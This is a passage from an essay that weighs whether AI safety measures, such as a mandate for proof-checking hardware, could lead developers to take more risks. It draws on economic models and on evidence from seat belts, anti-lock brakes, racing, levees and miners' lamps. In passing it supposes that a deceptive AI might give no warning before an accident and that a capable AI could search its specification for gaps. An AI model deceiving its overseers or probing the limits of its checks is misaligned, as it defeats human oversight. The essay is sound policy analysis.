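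Trammell compares the developer to a shopper buying carrots (capability) and potatoes (survival). Doubling *S* allows twice as much capability at the same probability of survival, so safety work is like an improvement in carrot farming. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but might buy more, fewer or the same number of potatoes. A government that mainly wanted people to eat potatoes would therefore be unwise to fund that improvement.

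The effect doesn't depend on the exponential formula. With *k* = 0 and a survival probability of 1 − *C*²/*S*, the developer's best choice is *C* = √(*S*/3). The survival probability is then two-thirds whatever *S* is, so safety work doesn't change it.

The order of the moves matters more than the exact curve. If the developer had to set *C* first and could not revise it, any later safety work would raise survival. A mandate would probably give developers time to respond, because protected chips would take years to replace unprotected ones and everyone would know they were coming. The developer might also cut its own safety work because outsiders were doing more. Economists usually call this crowding out, and Trammell's model excludes it to isolate the effect on *C*.

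The same equations apply to anyone who deploys something with one fixed bad outcome and a good outcome that improves with use. The numbers are only examples, since nobody has measured *S* or *k* for a real developer.

### How much the developer values life without AI

Changing *k* can turn a safety measure that backfires into one that helps. In each row of the table, *S* rises from 2 to 4:

| *k* | Change in *C* | Change in survival | Survival if *C* had stayed the same | Offset |
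|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 61% to 47% | 78% | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 37% to 37% | 61% | 1 |
| −1 | 3 to 5 | 22% to 29% | 47% | 0.75 |

A developer with *k* = 0 considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe, and it adds just enough risk to cancel the safety measure's gain. The measure improves the chance of survival only when *k* is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe. When *k* is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, safety work lowers the chance of survival.

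The developer with *k* = 1 is safer than the others both before and after the change, although this result seems to count against people who value the world as it is. It starts out more cautious, so it has more room to increase its risk-taking. At *S* = 1 it would have deployed nothing risky, with survival at 100%, and it starts taking risks because of the first improvements in safety. Trammell gives the example of aircraft. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

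A commenter on Trammell's model doubted that developers and safety researchers want different things. Many people in both groups think advanced AI could be enormously valuable, and they may disagree mainly about how dangerous it is. Trammell thought their preferences differed somewhat, but agreed that their disagreement about the danger might matter more. If so, persuading a developer that the danger is real could reduce risk more than making its system safer would.

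### When the developer misjudges its safety

Suppose instead that the developer believes *S* has risen from 2 to 4 when it is still 2. The developer again chooses *C* = 3, but survival is now e^(−3/2), or 22%, rather than the 47% it would have been had the improvement been real. The false belief alone lowers survival by 39 percentage points from the original 61%.

False assurance does not always make the offset larger. With *k* = 1, a developer that always thinks *S* is twice its true value chooses *C* = 2*S* − 1. When the true *S* rises from 2 to 4, *C* rises from 3 to 7 and survival falls from 22% to 17%. Survival is worse at both levels of safety than for a well-informed developer, but the offset is about 1.2 instead of 1.8 because the developer had already taken most of the extra risk before the safety measure arrived.

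The offset tends to grow when people overrate the improvement. If the developer treats every doubling of safety as a quadrupling, it will expand much more after each one. Underrating an improvement has the opposite effect. If *S* really doubled but the developer didn't realise it, *C* would stay at 1 and survival would rise to 78%. Trammell notes that this would be hard to exploit, because a developer usually has to know about a safety technique to use it. It would be harder still under a mandate, because the certificate would make the protection public.

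Some AI safety researchers object that the same worry would apply to most fields of engineering, where engineers made things safer without thinking much about risk compensation and accidents still fell. Others reply that AI is different because developers can build it without understanding it well. Research then tends to fix the dangers people already know about, so perceived risk can fall much further than actual risk. This is a reasonable argument for expecting more false assurance with AI than with cars, but it doesn't show that developers would take more risks as a result.

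### When the developer has nothing more to gain

In the model so far, the developer's gain from raising *C* has had no limit. This produces an absurd result if we include the hospital group's error. The true *S* rises 4.8 times, from 2 to 9.6, but the developer believes it has risen a hundredfold, to 200. With *k* = 1, the developer raises *C* from 1 to 199, and the probability of survival is about one in a billion. Real developers run out of customers, computing power and money long before *C* gets that high.

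Trammell therefore limits *C* to the level the developer would choose if safety were no concern. Restraint is the gap between this limit and what the developer deploys. If the limit is 1, the developer in the first example has no restraint to give up. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, *C* stays at 1, survival rises from 61% to 78%, and the offset is zero. A legal cap on *C* would have the same effect.

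Now suppose the limit is 3 and *k* is still 1. At *S* = 2 the developer chooses *C* = 1, so its restraint is 2. As *S* rises to 4, it uses up all this restraint and survival falls to 47%. Beyond that point it can't expand any further, so more safety only helps:

| *S* | *C* | Restraint | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 61% |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 78% |

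Safety has to triple, from 2 to 6, to bring survival back to 61%, and it has to reach 12 to give the 78% that *S* = 4 would have given if *C* had not changed. At least in the model, a safety programme that stops halfway could leave people worse off than no programme at all.

Trammell expects this fall followed by a rise to be typical when *k* is positive and *C* has a limit. Once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because flying them as recklessly as possible would gain passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. Heroin may be at the other extreme, because its danger keeps most people away and its current use is probably far below what it would be if it were harmless. Trammell suggests that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, it might eventually cause more deaths than alcohol does now, because more people would use it.

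The sudden stop at the limit is artificial. As a developer nears the most capability it could want, each further gain benefits it less, so even a small danger may hold it back a little. Compensation would then fade gradually instead of ending at one value of *S*. Similarly, making aircraft 1% safer might make pilots slightly more careless, but by less than 1%.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats capability restraint as separate from safety progress and risk evaluation. The distinction is useful because, in Trammell's model, safety progress can lead developers to exercise less restraint. A mandate should therefore get credit only for the safety that remains after developers respond to it.

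### Why compensation is usually partial

Trammell concludes that added risk-taking can more than cancel a safety gain if the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe and is holding back a lot because of safety concerns. Studies of safety measures, though, usually find at least some improvement. One reason is that users often were not holding back much to begin with. Another is that a more capable system takes time to build and deploy, and until then the extra safety is a pure gain.

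Delay also makes the effect hard to measure. A researcher who sees no change in deployment a month after publishing a safety technique has learned little about the long run. The introduction to *Quotes*, a forum post that collects remarks on how AI safety efforts can backfire, argues that nobody can weigh such effects precisely enough to say, without an arbitrary judgement, whether a given effort does more good than harm. That may be too pessimistic for a mandate. A regulator can't measure *k*, but can still record how quickly developers expand and compare that with the break-even point.

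A commenter objected that Trammell's condition about restraint does not describe AI developers. The commenter saw little sign that developers were holding back much, and thought they might never start. In that case, no added risk-taking would offset the benefit of safety work. Even if developers were more restrained, the commenter added, much safety research would help people form a shared understanding of the danger, making it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer goes ahead alone.

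Trammell largely accepted this. He thought restraint was low at the time and said it was not obvious to him that compensation was a serious problem for AI. But he thought there was a good chance that this would change. If developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with a large risk of catastrophe, they might hold back a great deal, and new safety measures could then lead them to hold back less. A mandate would be aimed at such systems, so its effect today could be a poor guide to its effect once they exist.

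A regulator's rule can also backfire when several companies share the development choices. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a weak safety standard can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. Suitable standards for both the creator and the specialists improve both safety and performance, partly because each can rely on the other's commitment. The loss of safety under a weak standard depends on how the companies divide the work and the revenue, so it can occur even if nobody has become less afraid of AI.

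### The climber who is certain to fall

Trammell's developer may or may not cause a catastrophe, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, consider what follows if some failure is certain. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. She will break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls from higher up, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

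The argument about AI has the same form:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something that we expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion most people find absurd, and they challenge readers to say which premise is wrong.

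The argument doesn't apply to many safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't allow them to become more dangerous, and locking a front door doesn't help burglars become more powerful. Proof-checking hardware is harder to classify. It would be like the chalk if it persuaded people to run much more powerful AI that could still fail in ways the specification doesn't cover. If it also limited what a failing system could do, it would be closer to another of the philosophers' examples, handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she falls. The philosophers accept that providing these handles could be a great idea.

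The break-even rule shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Suppose that without a safety measure AI is certain to fail, causing one unit of harm. With the measure it fails with probability *p*, causing *D* units of harm. The measure makes things worse only if *p* × *D* is more than 1. If a later failure would be three times as bad, the measure still helps as long as the chance of failure is below one-third. In the argument, *p* is 1, so any increase in harm means the measure makes things worse.

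In an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one reader asked whether this assumed the conclusion. That is a little unfair, because failure does become likely over a long enough period if the danger never goes away. A 1% chance of failure each year adds up to about 63% over a century and more than 99% over 500 years. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and shrank by 5% every year, the chance that a failure ever happened would be only about 18%.

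Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety will improve faster than danger "Optimistic Optimism", and give several reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on people who write code, set rules and operate switches, and those people can only be so reliable. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while causing damage requires no such precision. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and at some point the danger will exceed the safety. The later this happens, the more powerful the AI will be.

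Machine-checked proofs partly address the first two doubts, but human error can still affect the specification and the world model. A mandate would justify optimism about the harms its specifications cover well, but much less optimism about other harms.

Another response is to prepare for failure instead of trying to prevent it. This challenges the second premise, because a more powerful system need not do more damage if the damage is contained. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind are useful, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that AI has released, but they argue that such measures may also change when failure happens. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before failure, so that a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of harm. If a measure makes year 5 and year 15 equally likely, the average date is the same, but the expected harm rises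 to (25 + 225)/2, or 125. This is a concern if harm grows that quickly and containment does nothing to reduce it, but a measure that also halved the harm would bring it down to 62.5, below the original 100.

The third premise depends on restraint, as Trammell's result does. One reader in the same discussion replied to Cappelen and colleagues that developers seem to be "rushing in headlong" even without any promising way to align their systems. If so, the climber will go up with or without the chalk, and refusing it only worsens the grip. Another reader pointed out that the main safety measure some advocates want is a pause in development, which would stop the climb. The argument gives no reason to oppose a pause, or a mandate so strict that it keeps the most powerful systems off the hardware.

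Judging everything by the first failure can also mislead. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Doing so makes the first successful attack much worse, because it now hits the town, but it also saves 2,000 lives. They agree that you should save the village, but reply that AI is less predictable. A small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and safety measures might attract money that brings the final disaster forward. Both effects are possible, but they depend on how people respond, and each needs its own evidence.

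Cappelen and Hawthorne, writing with Simon Goldstein, extend the point about small disasters. They argue that preventing AI accidents could increase the risk of human extinction, because accidents might persuade the public to support a ban on research into dangerous AI. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. The accidents also might not help, because companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning.

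In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they do not propose causing accidents or allowing them to happen. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when one occurs. This position answers much of the ethical objection and is compatible with preventing every accident one can. Still, if the mandated hardware stopped most small accidents but not the worst ones, the public would see fewer signs of danger and might allow more powerful systems, even though the risk of a catastrophe had not fallen.

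## Weigh the evidence from drivers and households

Theoretical models can show how extra risk-taking might cancel a safety gain, but finding out how often it does requires measurement. Most measurements come from roads, where governments have required protections for millions of people and counted deaths before and after.

Even if seat belts made drivers careless, driver deaths might still fall because belts save drivers who crash, though by less than engineers had expected. Researchers therefore often look at people whom the protection can't help. A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so a rise in pedestrian deaths after a seat-belt law suggests that drivers have become less careful.

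### Safety rules for American cars

From the mid-1960s, US rules required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, and other safety features. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them.

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how Peltzman tested this on US data from 1947 to 1972. Peltzman modelled the death rate before the rules using income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend, then projected the model forward to estimate the death rate without the rules. The rules appeared to have had no effect on the highway death rate, an offset of about 1. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents that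 damaged only property had become more common, as one would expect if people were driving less carefully.

The main weakness is that Peltzman had to project how deaths in the United States would have changed without the rules. If they would have risen faster than his model projected, the rules saved lives that he missed.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other research in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. This doesn't refute Peltzman by itself, because he accepted that the features helped in a crash but argued that crashes had become more frequent. Studies that also counted deaths outside the car challenged him more strongly. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975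 and 1978 and associated the standards with some 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of the shift Peltzman found.

Crandall and Graham used a method closer to Peltzman's. Their 1984 study, which Vrolix summarises, extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Peltzman's finding that some compensation occurs has therefore held up better than his finding that it was complete.

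### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws are easier to study because US states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They had figures for how many people wore belts, which most earlier studies lacked.

Belt use is a choice, and people may be more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. A simple comparison could then make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav got three quite different answers about deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, depending on how they handled this problem:

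| What they compared | Change in these deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1% |
|---|---|
| States with one another | up 0.16% |
| Each state with itself over time | down 0.12% |
| Only the changes in belt use that laws brought about | down 0.04%, too small to distinguish from zero |

The comparison between states reproduces earlier results that researchers had read as evidence of compensation. The last row is the most reliable, because states mostly passed belt laws when politics allowed rather than because deaths were rising. That row provides no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

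It also doesn't rule out a modest effect. The statistical uncertainty around the last estimate runs from a fall of about 0.28% in deaths outside vehicles to a rise of about 0.20%. Each year about 35,000 people died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. A 1% rise in belt use prevented about 0.13% of the deaths inside, or 47. At the worst end of the range, it would also have caused about 10 deaths outside, cancelling about a fifth of the gain. The full offset could be somewhat larger, since the 47 is what remains after subtracting any deaths from extra crashes among the belt-wearers themselves.

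In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, deaths outside vehicles rose by roughly 9% where police could stop drivers merely for not wearing a belt. They could not explain this increase, and it disappeared when they changed the form of the equation. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data up to 2019. They found that the stricter laws reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5% to 9% and, in their main analyses, had no effect on deaths outside. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside rose in three of four versions of the analysis after states made an existing law stricter. Overall, the studies show a clear benefit and little risk compensation, although a few results suggest more.

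Other studies found more compensation. Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham, using US data from 1975 to 1987, found about 8% fewer deaths among car occupants. In states with weaker enforcement, they also found 8.7% more deaths among pedestrians and 14.3% more among cyclists. Even if the total of 5,000 deaths outside vehicles had risen by 14.3%, that would be about 700 more deaths, a quarter of the 2,800 that an 8% reduction would prevent inside vehicles. So even studies that find compensation can imply that most of the gain remains.

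Some drivers do speed up when they start wearing a seat belt. Janssen had people who normally went without a belt wear one on a 105 km motorway route in the Netherlands, and they drove faster. In a follow-up, new belt-wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely. Such an effect may be real but too small to show up in national death figures.

Cohen and Einav measured deaths per mile, so they would have missed any extra miles that people drove because they felt safer. Deaths per mile fell over the period they studied, while total deaths stayed roughly constant because Americans drove more. Most of the extra driving probably had nothing to do with belts, but safer cars might make people more willing to drive in bad weather or let their teenagers drive. Growth in exposure would be a central concern with proof-checking hardware, and the best seat-belt studies provide little evidence about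 it.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop, so the driver can still steer. They help most on slippery roads. In the early 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested whether drivers would offset this benefit by taking more risks. Their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, describes how they randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without ABS, so that careful drivers could not choose the safer ones.

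The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Vrolix, their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to take evasive action. In a later year at the same company, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

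This is the best experimental evidence for an offset near 1. But it comes from professional drivers at one company, and accidents are rare enough that a real benefit could have gone undetected.

Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly. Sagberg and colleagues filmed them on the road to the airport and found that those with ABS stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others. At 90 km/h, the difference is about 15 metres. The drivers were not randomly assigned to their taxis, so some of this difference may reflect differences between the drivers themselves.

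Private motorists may respond less. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, lent six instrumented cars to drivers for two months at a time, with ABS working for one month and conventional brakes for the other. The type of brake had no significant effect on any measure of how people drove. The design is strong because it compares each driver with themselves, and the everyday setting makes the result more persuasive than a laboratory test. However, a month may be too short for drivers to learn what the brakes can do.

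Crash statistics can make compensation look larger than it is. Evans and Gerrish studied collisions in five states and found that on wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. Those rear impacts shouldn't be counted as recklessness by the driver with ABS. On dry roads, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to run into a moving car in front, which better braking can't explain, although that estimate was quite uncertain.

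### Racing drivers

Car races avoid many of the differences that make driving on ordinary roads hard to study. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Russell Sobel explained that he could compare the same drivers in NASCAR, the leading American stock car racing organisation, on the same tracks and in the same weather, as their cars became safer.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence of compensation. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) gives their estimate, from races between 1972 and 1993, that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 10% less harm per crash and 2% more crashes, the offset is

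0.9 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.18.

Drivers crashed more often, but the increase was too small to raise the number of injuries. Sobel and Nesbit also followed five drivers with long careers and found that they had more accidents as the cars improved. Following the same drivers avoids comparing different people, though the five also grew older.

Pope and Tollison (2010) studied a later rule in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck. Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track and greater danger to spectators and pit crews. The device protected only the drivers, so people who gained nothing from it bore part of the added risk. NASCAR made other safety changes in the same decade, which makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to one rule.

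Formula One drivers may have completely offset the benefit of safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimate covers only eleven years of a small sport, so a few crashes could have changed it noticeably. Still, the result makes sense because racing drivers win by driving as fast as they are willing to risk.

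### Medicine caps, helmets and cruise control

A safety measure can also lead people to drop another precaution. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi studied poisonings from aspirin and other painkillers after child-resistant packaging was introduced. The title refers to the idea that such packaging lulls parents into taking less care. A parent who trusts the cap might leave the bottle on a bedside table instead of locking it away.

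If a cap stopped nine out of ten children who got hold of a bottle, parents would have to leave bottles within reach ten times as often to cancel the benefit. But their carelessness might spread to medicines without such caps, where children would have no added protection. Poisoning figures don't directly show where parents kept their bottles, so we can use them more easily to suggest this explanation than to prove it.

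The findings on bicycle helmets are mixed but mostly reassuring. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that helmets reduced cyclists' injuries and that evidence of harmful side effects was limited. One study found no effect on cycling speed, while another found that men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. Cyclists who said they always wore a helmet reported more risky situations, but people who ride in dangerous places may have more reason to wear one.

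In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although a helmet could not protect them from anything in the laboratory. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety without realizing it. If so, a safety measure could encourage risks that it does nothing to reduce. But laboratory scores don't measure injuries on the road, so the pooled injury data should count for more.

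Some of the clearest evidence of false assurance comes from early studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The systems in these studies could not detect stationary vehicles. In a simulator study by Nilsson, which Vrolix describes, drivers using the system ran into stationary queues more often than those without it. They knew its limitations but still seemed to expect it to cope. In a study by Stanton and colleagues, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed, although it had not changed their speed or following distance while it worked.

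The samples were small, but the pattern is worrying. Stanton's drivers showed no extra risk-taking on ordinary journeys, and the problem became visible only when they had to take over. Nilsson's result also suggests that telling people about a system's limits may not be enough to make them act accordingly.

### Whether people restore a fixed level of risk

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts the Munich and Formula One results. In Wilde's account, the accident rate affects how dangerous driving seems, so drivers keep readjusting towards their target level of risk. On this view, only changing the target can make a lasting difference, so Wilde favoured measures such as rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

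Supporters often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their old level within a year or two. This shows that people take more care when they feel unsafe, but it is weak evidence for a fixed target level of risk. Driving on the right is not inherently safer, so almost any theory would predict a return to normal once people got used to it.

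A better test is whether a lasting protection has a lasting effect. Anderson and colleagues found that the stricter seat-belt laws reduced deaths inside vehicles by about 5% in the year they took effect and by 8–9% after four or more years. If drivers had been restoring a target level of risk, the benefit should have faded, but it grew. Road lighting is another counterexample. Every driver can see it, yet a review by Elvik found that lighting a previously dark road reduces fatal accidents in darkness by an average of 64%.

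Critics also object that Wilde never explained how people set their target risk level or how a researcher could measure it. Without a measurement, a supporter can explain any lasting fall in deaths by saying the target changed. Most researchers accept that people adjust to some safety measures, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they always adjust fully.

### When people compensate

A more useful theory would predict which protections people will compensate for. Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention in 2000, reviewed the evidence and proposed four conditions:

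- **People notice the protection.** A driver feels better brakes at every hard stop but may forget that the car has an airbag.
- **It affects them.** It makes the task easier or makes them feel safer.
- **They have a motive to change.** They gain something from the extra risk, such as time, money or excitement.
- **They are free to change.** Strict enforcement can leave them little room to take more risk.

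If one of these is missing, Hedlund expects little or no compensation. These conditions fit the studies fairly well. A taxi driver can feel ABS working, may earn more by finishing trips sooner, and decides how fast to drive. A racing driver has an even stronger motive. A commuter in a seat belt feels the belt but gains little from driving more dangerously, especially with police on the road.

Elvik adds that compensation is more likely when people were already careful about the danger. If a narrow road is widened, drivers who had slowed down for it will probably speed up, but the others have no caution to give up. This is the same idea as restraint in Trammell's model of AI developers.

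Several researchers also think people compensate more for protections that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than for ones that only reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers get regular feedback from brakes and almost none from airbags. The racing evidence complicates this, because Formula One drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying in a crash. They probably thought about that chance much more than most motorists do.

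### How the cases compare

The offsets below are rough, and some studies measured changes in behaviour that nobody can convert into a number.

| Protection | Direction and rough size of the offset | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules | About 1 in Peltzman's study, well below 1 in later work | Weak to moderate: depends heavily on what the model includes |
| US seat-belt laws | Near 0 in the best studies, perhaps up to a quarter in others | Strong for deaths per mile, weak for extra driving |
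| ABS in Munich taxis | About 1 | Moderate: random assignment, but one company and few accidents |
| ABS in private cars | None detected | Moderate: compared drivers with themselves, but only for a month each |
| Safer NASCAR cars | About 0.2, with added danger to bystanders after a later rule | Moderate: good records, but unusual drivers |
| Safer Formula One cars | About 1 | Weak to moderate: small sport, few casualties |
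| Child-resistant caps | Possibly less care with medicines, size uncertain | Weak: no direct record of what parents did |
| Bicycle helmets | Probably small | Moderate: injury data reassuring, behaviour studies mixed |
| Adaptive cruise control | Worse reactions when the system fails, no reliable offset | Weak to moderate: small experiments |

Individuals do compensate for added protection, but usually only in part, and they tend to compensate more where speed brings a reward. An offset between 0 and 0.25 is a reasonable starting guess for ordinary users. A regulator should allow for an offset near 1 when people notice the protection and profit from taking more risk. Even these figures may be too low for an organisation because, unlike a driver who trusts the brakes, it can greatly expand its operations as well as take more risk in each one.

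## Weigh the evidence from builders, mine owners and banks

The decisions of people who approve houses behind a levee, or send men into a gassy coal seam, are a closer guide to a mandate than the road studies. A taxi driver who relies too much on better brakes is in the taxi when it crashes, but these decision-makers are usually elsewhere when the levee fails or the mine explodes. Under a mandate, companies and governments would similarly decide how much AI to run on the protected hardware, while other people bore much of the loss.

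### Levees and the houses behind them

A levee is an embankment that keeps water off low ground, up to a certain height. The usual standard in the United States is the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. The chance of at least one flood that big during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, which is more than the name suggests. Once federal officials accept that a levee meets the standard, they stop requiring most borrowers behind it to buy flood insurance, so homeowners can drop their insurance because the levee has official approval.

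The geographer Gilbert White described the effect on builders in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), before anyone could measure it well. He called flood losses "largely acts of man" because in most places the rivers had changed little while people moved into their path. The federal government paid for most large flood works and did not require towns to limit building in return. White thought owners who had to pay for their own insurance or flood-proofing would give up sites that weren't worth the expense, while publicly funded protection encouraged them to stay and others to join them. This is moral hazard, which could occur even if every owner knew exactly how high the levee was.

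According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, White and five colleagues reported in 1958 that average yearly flood losses were still rising at much the same rate after the country had spent $4 billion on flood protection in 21 years. Some developers started building as soon as the government announced new flood works, before construction of the works had begun. The national loss figures can't show that levees caused the rise, because the country was also becoming richer and more crowded.

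Later researchers compared protected land with other land. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimated that new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50% compared with areas without them. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of annual land-use maps. After a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more on the protected floodplain than in the surrounding county. Counties varied a lot, and growth slowed in some. The effect seems to have reversed over the decades, which the team attributed to stricter floodplain laws.

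A 50% rise in the rate of building is much less than a 50% rise in the number of houses. Suppose a town would have grown by 2% a year and a levee raises that to 3%. After 20 years the town has about 1.22 times as many houses as it would have had. Suppose also that, without the levee, a small flood does one unit of damage every ten years on average and a great flood does ten units once a century. Expected damage is then

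0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 units a year.

The levee stops the small floods but not the great one, so it halves the expected damage to 0.1. The extra houses raise it to 0.122, an offset of 0.22. The levee is still well worth having on average, but the great flood now does 12.2 units of damage instead of 10.

New Orleans is a severe case of this. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, describe how the government enlarged the levee system after a hurricane in 1965. The new system doubled the protected area, and planners counted the expected new building among the benefits that justified the project. By 2005 half the city's people lived below sea level. Then Hurricane Katrina broke the floodwalls, and water covered about 80% of the city, five metres deep in places. An estimated 1,570 people died in Louisiana, and New Orleans lost some $40–50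 billion.

Bad engineering also caused part of the disaster, because some floodwalls gave way before the water reached the height they were supposed to withstand. Still, many of the flooded suburbs would probably not have existed without the levees and the drainage that came with them. People also kept building on low ground despite frequent disasters. New Orleans had 27 major floods and hurricanes in 288 years, about one every 11 years, and after each one people rebuilt and often expanded. For a time they made the levees a foot higher than the last high water, which protected the city against a similar flood but not a much higher one.

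Most published research finds some such effect. Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of levees and similar measures. They counted 39 with conclusive evidence that protection had raised risk and three that found the effect absent or reduced. That ratio probably overstates how common the effect is, because researchers tend to study places where something has gone wrong. Fusinato and colleagues also note that 24 of the studies measured only exposure, such as the number of houses behind a levee. Exposure can grow without raising overall risk if the levee reduces the risk to each house enough to offset the added houses, or if residents prepare in other ways.

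*Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a realistic coastal city in which the size of the effect depended heavily on assumptions about how households respond to danger. A regulator therefore shouldn't apply an estimate from one place to another, let alone from levees to chips.

An average can also hide the people a protection harms. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a Mississippi levee district whose levees prevented $51 million of damage a year but raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, found it paradoxical that local governments neglect such dangers even though their own citizens suffer most in a disaster.

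Some of the added exposure is worthwhile. In *Moral Hazard vs. Land Scarcity*, Avner and Hallegatte (2019) studied subsidised flood insurance, which also encourages building in risky places. The insurance increases flood losses, but the extra housing lowers rents across the city, including for tenants on high ground.

People also build up to the edge of an official danger zone. Researchers at NC State found that as much as 24% of American development occurs within 250 metres of a 100-year floodplain. If a mandate applied only to computers above a certain power, AI systems could similarly cluster just below the limit.

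The comparison with levees is weakest on how the protection fails. A correct proof does not wear out the way a levee does when its earth settles or its concrete cracks. But water presses on a levee only during a flood, while a capable AI system could search for gaps in its specification all the time.

### The miners' lamp

In 1815 Humphry Davy, a chemist at the Royal Institution in London, found that a flame inside a cylinder of fine wire gauze did not ignite the methane around it, because the gauze absorbed the heat. The engineer George Stephenson developed a safety lamp at about the same time. Davy's lamp was reliable only in fairly still air, because a strong draught could push the flame through the gauze. If the gauze tore, the lamp was no safer than a candle.

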